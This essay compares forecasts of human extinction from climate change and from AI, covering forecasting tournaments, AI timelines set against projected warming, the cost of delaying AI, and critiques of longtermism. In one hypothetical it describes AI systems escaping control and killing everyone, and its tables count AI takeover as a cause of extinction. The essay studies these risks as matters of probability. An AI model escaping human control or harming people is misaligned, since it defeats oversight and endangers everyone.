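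The choice of outcome can change an estimate greatly. A collapse that left 100,000 people alive with no hope of rebuilding would count in Ord's estimate but not in the tournament's extinction estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament also asked about catastrophes, defined as events that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. A deliberate pandemic could meet that definition in months. Warming would be much less likely to meet it, because famines that killed a billion people over thirty years would kill an average of about 2% of humanity every five years.

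The choice of period also affects which danger looks greater. Thirty years from 2024 is 2054, when warming will have reached about 2.1°C at the present rate. Most of the climate danger comes later, while many AI researchers expect the decisive years for AI to fall within those thirty years. Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not leading with probabilities. Evidence is sparse for hazards that have never happened or happened only in the distant past, and the six hazards arise from such different processes that they thought ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. They also had low confidence in any account of how a catastrophe would lead to collapse or extinction, the step that matters most for climate change.

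The format of the question can change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Staff at the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested it. The problem is worse for climate change than for AI, because someone who believes the climate risk is 1 in 100,000 has to write 0.001% on a percentage scale and may be tempted to write 0% or 1% instead.

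Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't so far shown which group to trust on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with 38 outcomes known by 2025, and finds almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI, but people who were wrong about a mathematics competition could still be right about extinction. The experts weren't a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts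 of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

### Where the interaction would be counted

Suppose a drought at 2°C of warming brings two nuclear powers close to war. Each hands its defences to poorly tested AI systems, which escape control and kill everyone. Ord would presumably attribute this extinction to AI. The tournament would also count it under AI. Good Judgment would attribute it to climate change, because it wouldn't have happened without the drought, and 80,000 Hours would treat it as an indirect climate risk. Adding Good Judgment's 1% to the tournament's 0.38% would therefore count the same deaths twice.

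The reverse sequence, in which AI weakens institutions and a famine then destroys them, is more likely to be missed altogether. The tournament has no climate entry, so forecasters would include this sequence in their extinction totals only if they happened to think of it. Willis and colleagues name interactions among hazards as one of four factors that drive changes in the overall risk, and they say that AI amplifies climate change and other dangers. But their hazard assessments mainly cover direct effects, so they would have no estimate for this famine either.

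One of Good Judgment's superforecasters listed rough chances of extinction by 2100 from six causes and guessed, for each cause, the share of cases in which climate change would be a necessary condition.

| Cause of extinction | Chance by 2100 | Share that needs climate change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
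| AI | 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown causes | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.005% |

The products add up to 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,000. AI contributes 1 in 10,000, a fifth of the total. The forecaster considered AI ten times more dangerous than nuclear war, but its contribution is small because an AI takeover seemed to depend little on climate change. If climate change were necessary in 10% of AI extinctions instead of 1%, the AI row would rise to 0.1% and the total to about 1 in 725. The forecaster presented the 1% as an illustration, and no study supports either share. Still, the table has the right structure because it accounts for how often one danger depends on the other, which multiplying Ord's two separate figures would not do.

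### AI dates and the warming expected by then

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a research group, is at the early end. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over most AI research in 2027, though the writers' best guesses were later. In April 2026, the project's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, it would grow more than 200-fold in three years.

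Metaculus users have recently forecast that a general AI system will arrive around 2033, with a 25% chance that it arrives before 2028 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045. Their definition requires a system that can pass for human in a two-hour interview and also assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

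| AI forecast | Date | Human-induced warming |
|---|---|---|
| AI research largely automated (*AI 2027* scenario) | 2027 | 1.4°C |
| General AI, Metaculus median | About 2033 | 1.6°C |
| General AI, start of Metaculus's latest quarter | 2045 | 1.9°C |
| General AI, superforecasters' median | 2047 | 2.0°C |
| General AI, experts' median | 2050 | 2.0°C |
| No general AI this century | 2100 | 2.8°C |

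The last row uses UNEP's projection under current policies, and the others assume that warming continues at 0.27°C per decade.

### The argument that AI will settle the matter first

If any date in the table except the last is right, advanced AI will arrive before warming goes much beyond 2°C, and the ice sheets would take centuries or longer to melt. Some people who work on AI risk conclude that most of the projected harm from climate change will never happen. They argue that AI will either kill everyone before warming reaches 3°C or do research so much better than people that clean energy and carbon removal become cheap. In their view, the climate after 2050 therefore depends mostly on what happens with AI before then.

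The argument holds for direct extinction from warming, which is unlikely this century and would come late. It is weaker for societal collapse, because severe droughts can occur before warming reaches 3°C. If the yearly chance of large losses in all four main maize exporters averaged 4% between 2033 and 2050, somewhat below Tigchelaar's 7% for a 2°C world, the chance of at least one such year would be 50%. That year would fall during the transition to advanced AI, when governments might be least able to handle a second emergency.

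AI may also stall. The median forecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100. Combined with a median date of 2050, this implies a chance of only about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The true chance may be higher, because the institute's earlier forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. But even on Metaculus's faster forecast, a quarter of the probability lies after 2045, and governments might deliberately slow AI down out of fear. If AI had a 70% chance of settling the climate question by 2050, cutting emissions would keep at least 30% of its value, which is still a strong reason to act when the alternative is 2.8°C of warming and rising.

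Another reply is that the emissions released in the meantime would be hard to undo. At the present rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would emit about 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between now and 2050, adding 0.45°C of warming. Reversing 0.1°C of that would mean capturing about 220 billion tonnes. At roughly 2 MWh of heat and electricity per tonne, this would take as much energy as all the electricity the world generates in about 15 years. A superintelligent AI might find a better process, but it would still have to build the plants and power them. No process would bring back dead coral reefs, and an ice sheet past its tipping point would be very hard to save.

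The hope of a technical fix can also become an excuse to delay cutting emissions. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. The evidence on how people respond to such promises is mixed. Christine Merk and colleagues found in 2016 that Germans who had learned about spraying particles to cool the planet bought more carbon offsets than those who hadn't. Companies that would have to pay for emission cuts have more to gain from delay than the people in that experiment.

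The tournament's record suggests that climate technologies tend to arrive later than predicted. Superforecasters expected machines that capture CO2 from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the two groups had predicted $4.50 and $3.50. The same forecasters underestimated progress in AI. One explanation for both errors is that software improves much faster than anyone can finance and build industrial plants. If that remains true after AI starts doing the research, AI will help the climate later than the timing argument assumes.

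### What a year of delay costs

People who oppose slowing down AI sometimes say that humanity needs it to deal with climate change. Extinction risk gives one way to price that claim. If climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in a century, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is p in

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.001,

which gives p ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. A ten-year delay in AI would add about 1 in 10,000, even on the generous assumption that AI would remove the whole climate danger on the day it arrived. The same method turns Ord's 1 in 10 for AI into a yearly chance of about 1 in 950.

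A delay would therefore need to make AI only slightly safer to reduce the total chance of extinction. The improvement needed depends on which estimates one accepts.

| Climate risk | Added by a ten-year delay | Cut needed in a 10% AI risk | Cut needed in a 0.38% AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per century (Hilton) | 0.001% | A 10,000th of it | 0.3% of it |
| 1 in 1,000 per century (Ord) | 0.01% | A 1,000th of it | 2.6% of it |
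| 1% by 2100 (Good Judgment's combined figure) | 0.13% | 1.3% of it | A third of it |

By Ord's figures, ten years of extra work would only have to reduce the AI risk from 10% to 9.99%. For someone with the highest climate estimate and the lowest AI estimate, the delay would have to remove a third of the AI risk, which is much harder to be confident about. But few people are likely to hold both estimates, because tournament participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others.

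Assuming the same chance every year overstates the near-term danger, because warming gets worse over time. If the climate risk rose in a straight line from zero in 2025 to its peak in 2125, with the same total of 1 in 1,000, a delay from 2033 to 2043 would add about 1 in 38,000, so concern for the climate alone does little to strengthen the case for hurrying. Delay looks worse once ordinary deaths count as well, since faster growth and better medicine might save millions of lives a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.

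Separately, delaying emissions cuts by ten years would add 0.19°C of warming, which would harm people well before extinction became a possibility.

### Whether existential-risk thinkers play down climate change

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of existential risk studies and now a fierce critic, thinks the field's ideas lead people to play down climate change. Torres mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *Against longtermism* (2021) argues that, on this view, a climate disaster that kills a great many people matters little as long as the survivors eventually recover. The essay draws on a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury add that stories about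 the end of the world centre on people who have been comfortable so far, and overlook Indigenous peoples who have already lived through the destruction of their own societies.

The moral disagreement affects which risk matters more. If climate change had a 1% chance of killing a billion people, a disaster humanity could recover from, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected loss among people now alive would be 10 million lives from the recoverable disaster and about 8 million from extinction. The recoverable disaster would therefore matter slightly more. A longtermist also counts the people who would never be born. Using the 80 trillion future people that Willis and colleagues mention as a possible number, the expected loss from extinction would be 80 billion lives, thousands of times more than from the recoverable disaster.

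Longtermism isn't the only reason to rank AI higher. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to about 820 million expected deaths among people alive today, far more than either climate danger in the example. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 31 million, which is still more. Someone who cares only about the present generation could therefore put AI first if they accept these probabilities. Torres's criticism is stronger against how longtermists value a recoverable disaster than against how they rank the two dangers.

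Some people within effective altruism share part of the worry. *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, a 2019 forum post by a listener to the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that parts of the movement might have underplayed the subject. Critics of the 2022 guide from 80,000 Hours saw no reason why the indirect risk should be at most ten times the direct one, since a danger can be almost incapable of killing everyone by itself and still make many other disasters more likely. Their logic is right, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is little more than a guess. Defenders replied that AI, pandemics and nuclear war have indirect effects too, and that almost anything harmful, even badly priced water, is a risk factor. This is a good reason not to count indirect effects for only one danger, but it doesn't show how large they are for climate change.

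Whether the charge of neglect is fair also depends on what a ranking measures. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) explains that the group ranks problems by how much good extra work would do, given what the rest of society already spends. The world invests about $2 trillion a year in clean energy, while most estimates of yearly spending on AI safety research have been in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Another $100 million would increase clean energy investment by 0.005% and AI safety spending by perhaps a fifth or more. The group can therefore rank climate change low while thinking it will do enormous harm, and it still recommends work on it. The tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the size of the AI risk, but both put AI among the priorities for extra resources. Readers who take the ranking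 as a list of the world's worst problems would reasonably find it dismissive of climate change, and writers in this field haven't always explained the difference.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A related complaint is that warnings about AI extinction draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

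The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry, so each new danger reduces their concern about the others. Darrick Evensen and colleagues found similar evidence for climate change in a natural experiment. They surveyed people in Britain before and during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that their concern about the climate had hardly changed. This also weakens Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's suggestion that a dramatic new danger pushes slower ones out of mind, at least for the public.

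Hoes and Gilardi showed participants headlines in a survey, which is a brief and mild exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the participants weren't ministers deciding what to put in a bill. Ministers have limited parliamentary time and public money, so they may have to choose between the two risks even though people can apparently worry about both. The experiments also asked only about AI's present harms, so they don't test whether fear of AI lowers support for climate policy. The competition for money is small so far. If donors moved $1 billion a year from AI safety to climate adaptation, probably more than they now spend on AI safety, it would cover 0.3% of the $305 billion that developing countries need.
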